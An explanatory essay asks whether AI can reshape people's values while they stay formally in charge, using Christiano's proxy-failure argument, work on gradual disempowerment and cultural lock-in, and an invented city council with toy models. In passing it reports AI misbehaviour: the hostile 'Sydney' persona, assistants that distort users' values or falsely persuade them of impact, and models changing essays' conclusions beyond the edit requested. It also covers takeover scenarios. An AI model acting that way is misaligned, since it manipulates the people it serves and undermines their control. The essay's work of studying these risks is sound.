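# When people stay formally in charge but AI has reshaped their values

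## The situation, and what control and values mean here

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" usually means that AI systems act outside human restraint. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that it typically concerns takeovers by capable systems whose goals conflict with those of people. AI could also change the course of a society without any takeover. Elections would still take place on schedule and the losers would leave office. Courts would hear cases, company boards would vote, and government departments would carry out the orders ministers signed. But all these people would want different things and judge policies by different standards than before, and AI systems would have done much to cause that change.

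Researchers disagree on whether this would be a loss of control, partly because they define the term differently. A narrow definition requires an AI system that operates outside anyone's control, while a broad one covers any case in which people can no longer set their own goals and achieve them. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, namely whether AI systems change lasting values at all and whether the people affected could notice and reverse the change.

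In the outcome at issue here, orders are carried out, and the people who approve them have thought about them and would defend them. Some better-known scenarios look similar but lack one of these features. The essay *What failure looks like* imagines military leaders who have only "nominal authority" because their increasingly automated forces ignore an order. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a press account of research on the slow transfer of work and decisions to AI, relays a warning that people may end up as thoughtless "approvers" of whatever their software proposes.

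### Formal authority and effective control

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, such as a vote, an office or a seat on a board. Effective control is the ability to choose a goal and reliably bring it about. A person can have one without the other even when no AI is involved. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled how this happens inside organisations. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that the executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

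Their model has an overseer, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects. Each may or may not learn what the available projects are worth. If the overseer learns it, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate learns it, he recommends his favourite and she accepts, because overruling him blind would risk something worse. She keeps the power to reverse him throughout. Her expected payoff is

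E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the probability that she is informed, e the probability that he is, B the worth to her of her favourite project, and g(E) the cost of informing herself. The remaining term, α, is the share of B that she can expect when he gets his favourite instead; Aghion and Tirole call it congruence. Take some made-up figures: an overloaded overseer who is informed one time in ten, and a diligent subordinate who is informed nine times in ten. His recommendation then settles 81 per cent of cases. With α at 0.8 she still gets about three quarters of B, before costs, so she has little to complain about. An AI adviser fits the subordinate's place easily, since it can go through far more material than the people it advises have time for.

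However, the model takes what the overseer wants as given. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, and remark that an overseer might raise it by recruiting and training subordinates who share her aims, or by writing rules that narrow their choices. In the outcome described above, the overseer's preferences change instead, and she comes to like recommendations that have stayed the same. α rises towards 1 and the formula shows a gain, because she gets nearly everything she now wants. A measure of control that only compares wishes with results cannot distinguish this from an adviser serving her well.

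### Opinions, preferences and values

"What people want" covers several things that change at different speeds. An opinion is a view on one issue, such as whether the town should build a car park. A preference compares two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A may be one person or a collective. Preferences can shift for reasons unrelated to deep commitments. In the same entry's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture.

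A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges outcomes. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter written for the European Social Survey, describes what he presents as common ground among theorists. Values are beliefs tied to feeling, and they refer to goals that a person finds desirable. They hold across situations, so someone who values honesty values it at work, in sport and in politics. People use them to judge policies, events and each other. People also rank their values, and the ranking guides action because nearly any act serves some values and works against others. Churchgoing, for example, may express tradition and conformity but work against hedonism and stimulation. Two councillors who hold the same values but rank them differently could therefore run a town very differently.

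People can easily miss a change in how they rank their own values. Schwartz (2022) notes that people are rarely aware of how their values affect everyday decisions, and that they become aware of them when a choice brings two values into conflict. Someone who seldom faces such a conflict has little chance to notice that their ranking has shifted.

The most common mistake observers make is to take a change of opinion for a change of values. Schwartz describes a test of a well-known four-item survey measure that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. People's deep commitments presumably had not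 changed with the wording. By the same reasoning, an experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's answers on a single policy shows a change of opinion, but is not enough to show a change of values.

Valuing something less is also different from believing something false about it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might give her a false belief by convincing her that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or she might have the facts right while the conversation presses her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection (or the reverse). Or she might keep her facts and her priorities, but let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position. Only the pressure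 on her priorities changes what she values, or at least how she applies her values. In practice the cases are hard to tell apart, because she would sign the same petition whether she had stopped caring about forests or believed there was no forest on the site.

### How AI could reach people's values

AI can reshape people's values most directly through conversation. A chatbot can argue for a position, or a user can ask it to judge what is right. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with that company's assistant, Claude, for the potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was rare, and the most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study measured potential because a transcript seldom shows whether the user's values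 changed afterwards. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher approval rate than the baseline. Developers who train on user approval may therefore be rewarding such conversations.

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually to raise predicted engagement such as clicks or viewing time. Without needing to argue for anything, it shows more of whatever holds attention, and over months this affects which people, fears and pleasures a user encounters every day. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say that recommendation algorithms, together with A/B testing (trying two versions on different users and keeping the one that performs better), have already made content increasingly addictive. Chin and colleagues list the radicalisation of social media users as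 one way AI can lead people to swap productive goals for unproductive ones.

Culture is the slowest and widest channel. Kulveit and colleagues use the word to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media, and treat these as variants that compete to spread. Until recently, people had to create every variant and pass it on. AI systems now produce songs, stories and essays, suggest phrasings to people who write their own, and take part in conversations. Once AI systems do enough of the creating, spreading and selecting, variants that are easy for them to handle gain an advantage, even if nobody intended it. People who never use AI can still absorb these variants from parents, teachers or friends who do.

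### Who holds control, and whose values prevail

A simple way to sort the possible outcomes is to ask separately who holds control and whose values prevail.

| | Values people held before the influence prevail | Other values prevail |
|---|---|---|
| **People hold control** | Ordinary self-government, with AI as a tool | People steer towards goals that they adopted under AI influence |
| **AI systems hold control** | AI systems run society as people would earlier have wished | AI systems take over and pursue goals of their own |

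The outcome appears to belong in the upper right cell, though that placement is open to doubt. People decide, institutions obey, and the results match values that people did not hold before.

The choice of row depends on what holding control involves. If it only requires that people's decisions take effect, people hold it. If it also requires that they set their own goals, it is unclear whether they do so when AI systems supplied the standard by which they chose those goals. If they don't, the case should move to the lower row, but it fits badly there too, because no AI system need be steering towards anything in particular. A feed built to maximise viewing time, for example, isn't designed to promote any policy on flood defences. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and the table has no cell for control that nobody holds. They add that control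 is always relative to somebody and to some level of goals. Voters may control this year's tax rate but have much less control over their beliefs about what taxes are for, while the company that tunes their feed may have gained some of the influence they lost.

The columns need a baseline of values from before the influence began, and that point is hard to date. Values also change without AI. Schwartz traces differences in people's priorities partly to inborn temperament and partly to social experience, such as education, occupation, migration, trauma, and changes in economic and political conditions. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and note that the modern Western attachment to individuality and freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If outside influences shape every generation's values,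 a move to the right-hand column cannot be a harm in itself. Sharma and colleagues call the affected judgements "inauthentic", which assumes we can tell a person's own values from those that someone or something else gave them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or disempower humanity, reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which surviving people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. It distinguishes this from ordinary delegation, in which people keep ways to change the objectives and the rules. A society in the upper right cell formally has all those ways and could vote differently next year, but it may have no one who wants to.

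### An invented city council

Imagine a city council with 10 budget units to spend each year. It divides them between services that residents rate highly right away, such as street repairs and public events, and services that may show no benefit for decades, such as flood defence. At the start, both kinds get a real share. The council then takes on an AI adviser, which drafts the budget options that members choose from. Members and voters get most of their news through media that AI systems curate.

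Members can reject any draft or end the adviser's contract, and they occasionally send a draft back. Voters turn out at the usual rate and replace some of the members. After ten years, every vote has been lawful, and almost all the money goes to services that residents notice at once. Members and voters sincerely approve of this. Both groups are roughly right about the risk of a serious flood, and nobody hid the river survey from them. But they give a future flood less weight than the town did ten years earlier. They would say that a council's first duty is to the people who live there now. Some of the members who say this were in office at the start and voted for the embankment.

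An outsider who compared the two budgets could see that the town's priorities had changed, but not whether the town had thought the matter through and changed its mind or had undergone value drift, a gradual change in values that nobody decided on. The budgets also wouldn't show whether the council has lost control, which is the question each of the views below has to address.

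## The argument that measured targets come to steer their overseers

Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend), argued in Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019) that this alone could gradually end human control over the future. The military leaders whose orders are ignored come from Part II, which concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The argument in Part I does not depend on such systems.

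### How proxies take over

Christiano begins with a campaigner who wants Bob, a voter, to choose Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever would win his vote. Both methods work for any goal that can be measured clearly and quickly. But neither helps Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants. To help him with that, an adviser has to understand why one choice would turn out better than another.

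It is often easier to improve a measure than to achieve the goal it is meant to track. Raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Institutions already tend to pursue such proxies in place of the goals themselves. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search through far more strategies than people can, including strategies that raise the number without serving the goal. A police force can make residents feel safer by preventing crime, or by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who want to do good with their profits may end up with advisers who only persuade them that they have had an effect.

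For a while people notice such failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems grow more complex, correcting the failures becomes too hard for people to reason through unaided, and it too requires trial and error. People then judge the corrections by some easily measured result. For example, a city that distrusts its satisfaction survey might have an AI system redesign it, and the city might then judge the redesign by whether complaints fall.

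In Christiano's scenario, human intentions have less and less influence on where society goes, even without a coup. He doubts there would be a single point when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and informed observers would disagree about whether the situation was bad. A state that held back would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

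*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. In the model, a person wants more of each of L features of the world. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another, and each feature has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a target that includes only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and the machine keeps raising its score on that target.

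If this process settles, every feature that the target omits ends up at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use what that frees up to raise a feature that the target includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the outcome may not even be bad.

The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Optimising an incomplete target will push the person's welfare below any given level, however low, if the lowest possible value of a feature the target omits is low enough. This holds for every incomplete target exactly when the feasible states above any given level of welfare form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this condition means that ever more of one thing cannot keep making up for an ever deeper shortage of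 another.

They illustrate the theorem with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's target includes only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Overall welfare rises at first, then levels off and drops, whichever two features the target includes.

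The invented council fits the simpler result. Let x be its spending on services that residents rate highly right away and y its spending on flood defence and other slow services, with x + y = 10. Suppose a budget's score under the council's original values is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either kind adds less than the one before. An even split scores 4.47, the highest possible score. Suppose the adviser then drafts budgets to raise the ratings residents give within the year. That target depends only on x, so y falls to its minimum of zero and the score falls to 3.16.

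The theorem about unlimited damage does not carry over, because spending can't go below nothing and the loss on this scale stops at 29 per cent. (If the score depended on the state of the town after a flood and not on the budget line, the floor would be much lower.)

It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to real systems. The reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, include this concern and another that the theorem's conditions are hard to interpret. One reviewer took the theorem to mean, roughly, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

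Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that developers can typically fix the objective. They consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Their own theorem is about far more capable systems. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues almost any fixed objective defined over outcomes causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe and limiting capability to the right degree produces valuable results. A municipal budget adviser need not be nearly that capable, so the council's case rests on the weaker claim that a fixed target takes resources away from whatever it leaves out.

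As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the person revise the target at intervals, based on the current state of resources. The council could do this when it passes its budget each year. Once y had dropped to 3, members who still held their original values could have told the adviser to count flood defence. If proxy failure were the only problem, we would therefore expect the council to complain and make repairs. The remedy works because what the person wants stays fixed while the target changes. Marklund and colleagues also treat the designer's preferences as given.

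### From a bad metric to changed people

Most of the people in Christiano's examples are wrong about the facts. The residents believe they are safe and the investors believe they have done some good, but both groups would object by their own standards if they learned the truth. The council members, however, know the flood risk and approve of the budget anyway. Christiano's story covers them only if it also explains how their standards changed.

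In the comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai listed dangers that the essay had left out, including AI-driven persuasion that makes everyone effectively insane and AI systems that lock in poor versions of human values. Christiano classed both as different problems from a failure to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Dai replied that mass persuasion seemed to him an extreme case of getting what we can measure. This is plausible, because a persuasion campaign is easy to score, but it leaves open how people come to care about a score for its own sake.

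The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a person adopts a simple metric as their own value, offers an answer. Council members might at first treat the ratings as evidence of how well they are serving the town, knowing that the ratings leave things out. But the predicted rating appears on every draft and lets them compare two budgets at a glance, whereas nobody can say what the embankment achieved this year. They might begin to argue in terms of ratings, then campaign on them, and eventually think that good government consists of services that residents rate highly. A member has adopted the metric as her own value once she funds street repairs over the embankment and sees nothing to regret. If she regrets the choice but makes it to keep her seat, she is only responding to an incentive.

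Someone who values only x can score a budget at 2√x. With the factor of 2, both scales start at 4.47, the score for an even split.

| Spending on x and y | Score by original values, √x + √y | Score by new values, 2√x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 7 and 3 | 4.38 | 5.29 |
| 9 and 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 6.32 |

Moving from an even split to spending everything on x lowers the town's score by 1.31 points under its original values but raises it from 4.47 to 6.32 under the new ones. Moving the first two units lowers the original score by only 0.09 points, while moving the last one lowers it by 0.84, so the original score also gives little early warning.

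Values can also shift in stages. Suppose √x has a weight of w and √y a weight of 2 − w, so that w = 1 represents the original values and w = 2 the new ones. At w = 1.5, the best budget is x = 9 and y = 1, which scores 5.00, while the even split still scores 4.47. If the budget follows the weights, no member votes for a budget she considers worse than the last one. Revising the target every year doesn't help here, because the people who revise it judge the result by their current weights.

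Even a metric that covers everything residents report wanting can reward a change in what they want. Suppose the city asks the adviser to raise residents' satisfaction with the whole budget, flood defence included. By their original values, the even split already gives the maximum satisfaction of 4.47, so reported satisfaction can rise further only if residents come to want something that is easier to supply. An adviser that only drafts budgets has little means of bringing this about, but the systems that curate local news may have more.

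### Would people reverse it?

Carl Shulman, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, called the halfway states "unstable". He argued that if people have fairly well aligned AI, they will use it at once to build better aligned AI and to undo most of the damage from systems such as click-maximising feeds. If they have lost the power to undo that damage, they will go on to lose control almost totally. Either way, a long period in which people formally govern while proxies steer their decisions seems unlikely.

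Christiano conceded much of this. He expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before a period of extremely rapid technological change, so the stage that Part I describes "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. He put the time before a robot takeover at perhaps on the order of a year, and admitted that the essay was misleading about this. He had focused on that stage because he thought it was the last one when people could still prevent the outcome. His median expectation was that they would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. A commenter quotes a later remark in which he described AI systems' pursuit of power as the main way the failure becomes permanent.

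The concession matters for values because the council's priorities took ten years to shift, and a stage that lasts one year leaves little room for that. If the stage lasts longer, Shulman's argument depends on somebody wanting the reversal. People who feel cheated by a feed will use better AI to fix it, but council members who score budgets at 2√x would ask the same AI for more street repairs. Shulman's objection is therefore strongest where the change has been uneven and enough people still hold the earlier values to press for a correction, and much weaker in a town where nearly everyone has changed.

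Rohin Shah, another commenter, expected Part I to be solved by default. He thought the story assumed that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, whereas people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. For the council, this might mean an assistant that asks members to compare this year's arguments with those from ten years ago, or that works out what the original values would have recommended. But Christiano's list of hard-to-measure goals includes helping someone find out what is true, and a company can test whether users like an assistant far more easily than whether it has made them wiser. Better reasoning also would not necessarily restore the earlier ranking, since members could use it to build a more consistent case for the new one. Shah's objection still holds to the extent that members would at least know they had changed.

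### Is any of this new?

The commenter Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Part I describes a future catastrophe or current events. He thought the problem was bad before machine learning, that existing systems have made it much worse, and that it is already nearly impossible to win an argument by appealing to something nobody can measure. Tobias Baumann was less worried. He wrote that organisations have always chased easy measurements, but that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure, so the problem may get better or worse. Christiano answered that machine learning largely means trying many things and doing more of what works, though he agreed that AI in general need not favour measurable goals.

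Baumann's point applies to the adviser. If it could credibly estimate the yearly flood damage that the embankment is expected to prevent, every draft would include a number for y, and members would have less reason to neglect it. Mowshowitz's point makes it harder to blame AI, because a council with opinion polls and a local newspaper could have drifted the same way. The claim that AI makes a difference then depends on how quickly and widely it causes such drift, and on how much of the drafting and the news passes through systems tuned to the same kind of reading.

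A longer reply, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) by the pseudonymous Grue_Slinky, raises three objections but does not claim that any of them is decisive.

The first objection, which Grue_Slinky draws from history, is that people usually try a new method on everything but soon stop using it where it fails to solve their problem. George Dantzig, who invented a widely used method for finding the best mix of things under fixed constraints, once had a computer plan his diet. The plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failures, he went back to a common-sense diet.

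Defenders of Part I replied that Dantzig could decline the advice, while the systems in Christiano's story act with some autonomy, and that the story concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy. Neither reply helps much with the council, which can also decline every draft. The difference is that Dantzig kept his sense of what a meal should be and saw at once that the vinegar was absurd, whereas people whose weights have been moving towards a budget of 9 and 1 do not find it absurd.

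Grue_Slinky also saw no sign of the process by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. One defender pointed to unfair classifiers as early evidence, since nobody can directly measure fairness. Another quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who holds that feeds trained to maximise clicks change their users to make them more predictable. The same defender noted Yann LeCun's response that Facebook had changed this some time ago. Grue_Slinky wrote before chatbots came into general use, so the lack of evidence was a stronger objection then than it is now. But Russell's claim is about measurable effects, and a quotation cannot establish it.

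The remaining objection is that Christiano picks out one weakness of machine learning among several. Systems of that time also did badly without large datasets or when a task required understanding cause and effect, and one could tell a story of decline about each of these weaknesses. A defender replied that he expected progress to remove the others, and thought the difficulty of getting systems to do what people mean, rather than what they measure, was the most likely to remain. Measurement also deserves separate attention when values are at issue because a person can adopt a rating as a goal in life, while it is hard to see how anyone could come to value the size of a dataset in that way.

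### The verdict on the council

Christiano's argument, combined with value capture, implies that the council has lost control in the broad sense. Its members can pass any budget they like, but they now choose by the ratings and judge every correction by them too. No AI system has gained the control they lost. The adviser has no goal for the embankment, and would draft a budget for a new one if that raised the ratings.

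The verdict holds only if the ratings came first and the members' priorities changed because the ratings were always in front of them. Suppose the town had debated its duties to future residents, decided it had given those duties too much weight, and only then told the adviser to work from the ratings. The budget would still be 10 and 0, and members would still score it at 6.32, but on this view the council would be governing itself. The minutes of old meetings might show which happened. If members cited the ratings as a reason to cut flood defence while still saying they cared about it as much as before, that would suggest the ratings came first.

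## The argument that culture stops answering to people

Christiano's argument depends on people pursuing a metric. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a society's values could change without a metric, as cultural variants compete to spread. Some variants, such as recipes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread like parasites, by coercing people or exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

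Kulveit and colleagues think that culture has stayed roughly beneficial to people because cultural variants have depended on human hosts. A useful variant, such as a method of settling disputes, spread further because it helped the community that practised it prosper. A harmful variant could spread too, but a community that it badly damaged tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the variant disappeared with it. They admit that this protection was far from perfect. People also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and decisions about what to publish.

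Earlier inventions such as the printing press left the writing and reading to people. If AI systems take over both, an idea could persist without a thriving community to support it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of this change. AI companions offer patience and affection that other people often can't, and AI-made stories and songs are cheap and easy to tailor to each person. Once most conversation and entertainment depends on AI, anyone who refuses to use it also loses touch with other people.

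### A toy model of selection

A small model, made up for illustration, shows how the human limit might give way. Suppose that an idea's following grows each year at the rate

(1 − s)·h + s·a

where s is the share of its spread that runs through AI systems, h the rate at which it would grow if only people passed it on, and a the rate if only AI systems did. In the council's town, the idea might be that a council's first duty is to the people who live there now. Let h be −0.02, because residents who have seen a flood tend to argue against it, and let a be +0.03, because it makes for short, popular items that are easy to generate. The idea starts to spread once s passes 0.4.

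| Share of spread through AI (s) | Yearly growth | Following after 20 years, starting from 100 | Lowest h at which an idea holds its ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2% | 67 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1% | 82 | −0.0075 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | +1% | 122 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | +2% | 149 | −0.12 |
| 1 | +3% | 181 | no limit |

The last column keeps a at 0.03 and gives the lowest growth rate an idea could have among people without its following shrinking overall. When people do all the spreading, an idea dies out if they drop it faster than they take it up. At s = 0.8, an idea can survive even if its following would shrink by 12 per cent a year with only people spreading it.

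Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change. If h and a both become five times as large, the threshold stays at 0.4, but at s = 0.6 the following doubles in about 14 years instead of 70. In this model, speed alone does not change which ideas spread, but it leaves people less time to develop what they call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam and online radicalisation that societies acquired slowly and painfully. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems could quickly displace customs that took centuries to balance competing interests.

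The result depends heavily on *a*, which a company can make negative by training its systems to avoid an idea. The two channels are also less separate than the formula implies. A value affects a council vote only if members or voters hold it, so people still have to accept what AI systems offer them. The argument is therefore stronger for ideas that circulate mainly among AI systems than for the values of a human electorate.

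Even before AI, competition between communities was a weak safeguard against slow harms. A town can neglect its flood embankment for thirty dry years and outgrow neighbours that maintain theirs. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that cultures are already drifting because the pressures that once favoured helpful customs have weakened. If he is right, AI would add to a drift that began without it.

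### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, culture made for people flourishes while people's influence over culture as a whole shrinks. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, share their knowledge more widely and build closer ties with one another, but their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in. Similarly, people might enjoy more and better stories than ever, but AI systems would write most of them and choose who sees which. Human artists would work in niches or tailor their work to AI audiences, as some now tailor it to recommendation algorithms.

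Absolute disempowerment could take two forms. Culture might change so fast, and become so complex, that people could neither follow it nor benefit from it. Or AI systems might draw people into ideological conflicts they barely understood, and use those people as a resource. An ideology hostile to humanity has always needed enough living people to keep it going. If AI systems could keep it going instead, it could do far more damage.

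The council's town is at most a case of the milder kind. Its news is still for residents, who understand it and like it.

### If wants change too

Kulveit and colleagues define alignment, for AI systems and societies alike, as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want". They admit in a footnote that this is awkward for culture, because culture shapes what people want. A culture could change in any direction and still fully satisfy people if it also led them to like the result. Nothing in the town has become misaligned by this definition, since the members now prefer their budget to an even split.

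According to the footnote, we can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare, even if culture largely determines preferences. This answer is enough for the extreme cases, because people who cannot get food, or whom a movement sacrifices in a fight they don't understand, are badly off regardless of what they have come to want.

For the council, the answer depends on what welfare means. If it means getting what one wants, the argument is circular. If it means feeling good, the town may be better off, since residents enjoy the events and the smooth streets. If it means having things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as safety, then a flood that kills residents counts heavily against the budget. But in that case the complaint is that the town chose badly, which towns also do without AI. A culture that AI systems had pushed towards longer and healthier lives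 without anyone's agreement would also pass a welfare test.

Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer elsewhere in the paper, though not as a reply to this problem. They write that relative disempowerment is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but would leave people far less able to steer how culture develops. The toy model gives a rough measure of this. Suppose residents learn that the idea does more damage than they had thought, and h falls by 0.05. The idea's growth rate falls by the full 0.05 when people do all the spreading, but by only 0.01 when s is 0.8. The size of the fall shows how strongly culture still responds to people's experience, and we can calculate it without knowing what they originally wanted. Part of the difficulty remains, because people judge their experience by standards that the same culture has shaped. The argument also becomes one about control, and a culture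 could escape people's control without making them worse off.

### Feedback between people and models

The toy model treats people and AI systems as separate channels, but AI systems learn from what people write, and people read what AI systems produce. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile, defensive and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on that text. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small. The case also shows how much such patterns still depend on people, who spread Sydney because it fascinated them. AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the persona from appearing.

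Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled this kind of loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, and each takes a new, imprecise measurement every round. An AI system pools everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs. The AI system also treats their beliefs as independent evidence, although its earlier reports shaped them, so the same evidence gets counted repeatedly.

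Whether this matters depends on

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI system's. Each trip round the loop multiplies the repeated evidence by this amount. Below 1, the repeats fade and everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, they grow exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round. Early errors then swamp everything that people learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1.

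The condition seems easy to meet if the weights stay the same as the group grows, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group. If the AI system averaged people's beliefs, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, which means lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than they trust themselves.

The model also assumes there is a true answer, but nobody can measure the correct split between street repairs and flood defence. It could still explain why a council grows more and more certain of its priorities, if the adviser's drafts keep repeating the council's own opinions. But it cannot explain why the town came to favour street repairs. Measurements are as likely to be too high as too low, so another town might become just as certain that it should spend everything on embankments.

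Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an expert who got its views from the group without the group knowing. On all four topics, the range of opinion shrank and the group ended near one extreme. One topic was whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. The group began split, with an average near the middle of the scale, and ended about nine tenths of the way to one end. However, the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, and language models may be easier to persuade than people are.

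The third part of the study uses WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT on a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree, from general to specific, and picked out those related to morality, politics or religion. They measured the diversity of users' messages by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be on the tree. They expected diversity to fall over time, and to fall faster whenever the site switched to a model trained on newer human data.

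The results for the first prediction conflict, because the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The second prediction had more support. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with data. When the most active 1 per cent of users were followed individually, all six versions of the test pointed downwards after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant. The result on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

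Qiu and colleagues argue that other influences usually change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a model switch may be a sign that the switch caused it. But they are not certain why the drops occur, and they call their evidence preliminary. People may have asked the new model different questions because it was good at different things. Even if the new model did narrow what people wrote about, its style could have been the reason. The full loop would require that developers had trained it on data from people the old model had influenced. The messages also show only what people raised with a chatbot, which is a poor record of what they value.

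### Becoming more alike or moving the same way

The town's budget changes only when the members' values shift in a common direction, so a loss of diversity would not explain what happened to the council. Suppose that three members each divide a total weight of 2 between street repairs and flood defence, and that they give street repairs 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. If these weights converge to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the members have become more alike, but the middle one still wants an even split. If each weight instead rises by 0.5, to 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, the members disagree as much as before, but the middle one now wants to spend 9 on street repairs and 1 on flood defence.

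Most of the research is about people or texts becoming more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, reviews the controlled experiments and finds partial support for the worry. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model tuned to follow instructions made different authors' essays more similar. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but the collection less varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and GPT-4 themselves produced less diverse ideas than people did across five datasets.

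How people use the models makes a large difference. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The essays varied 70 to 78 per cent less in cohesion, or how well their parts connect, but their range of perspectives grew. Specific instructions also made the depth of argument more varied. No students took part in the rewriting, so the experiment cannot show how working with AI affects their thinking.

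Two experiments with human participants found no narrowing. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's product ideas became more diverse after they worked with a model that asked them questions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that story ideas did not become more alike when suggestions came from a varied set of AI personas, though the study had less statistical power than Doshi and Hauser's.

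There is less evidence of a common direction, and much of it is about texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When the students revised their own essays, the meaning shifted slightly and in many directions. When models from three companies revised the same drafts, the shifts were larger and all towards support for self-driving cars. The models often changed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct the grammar.

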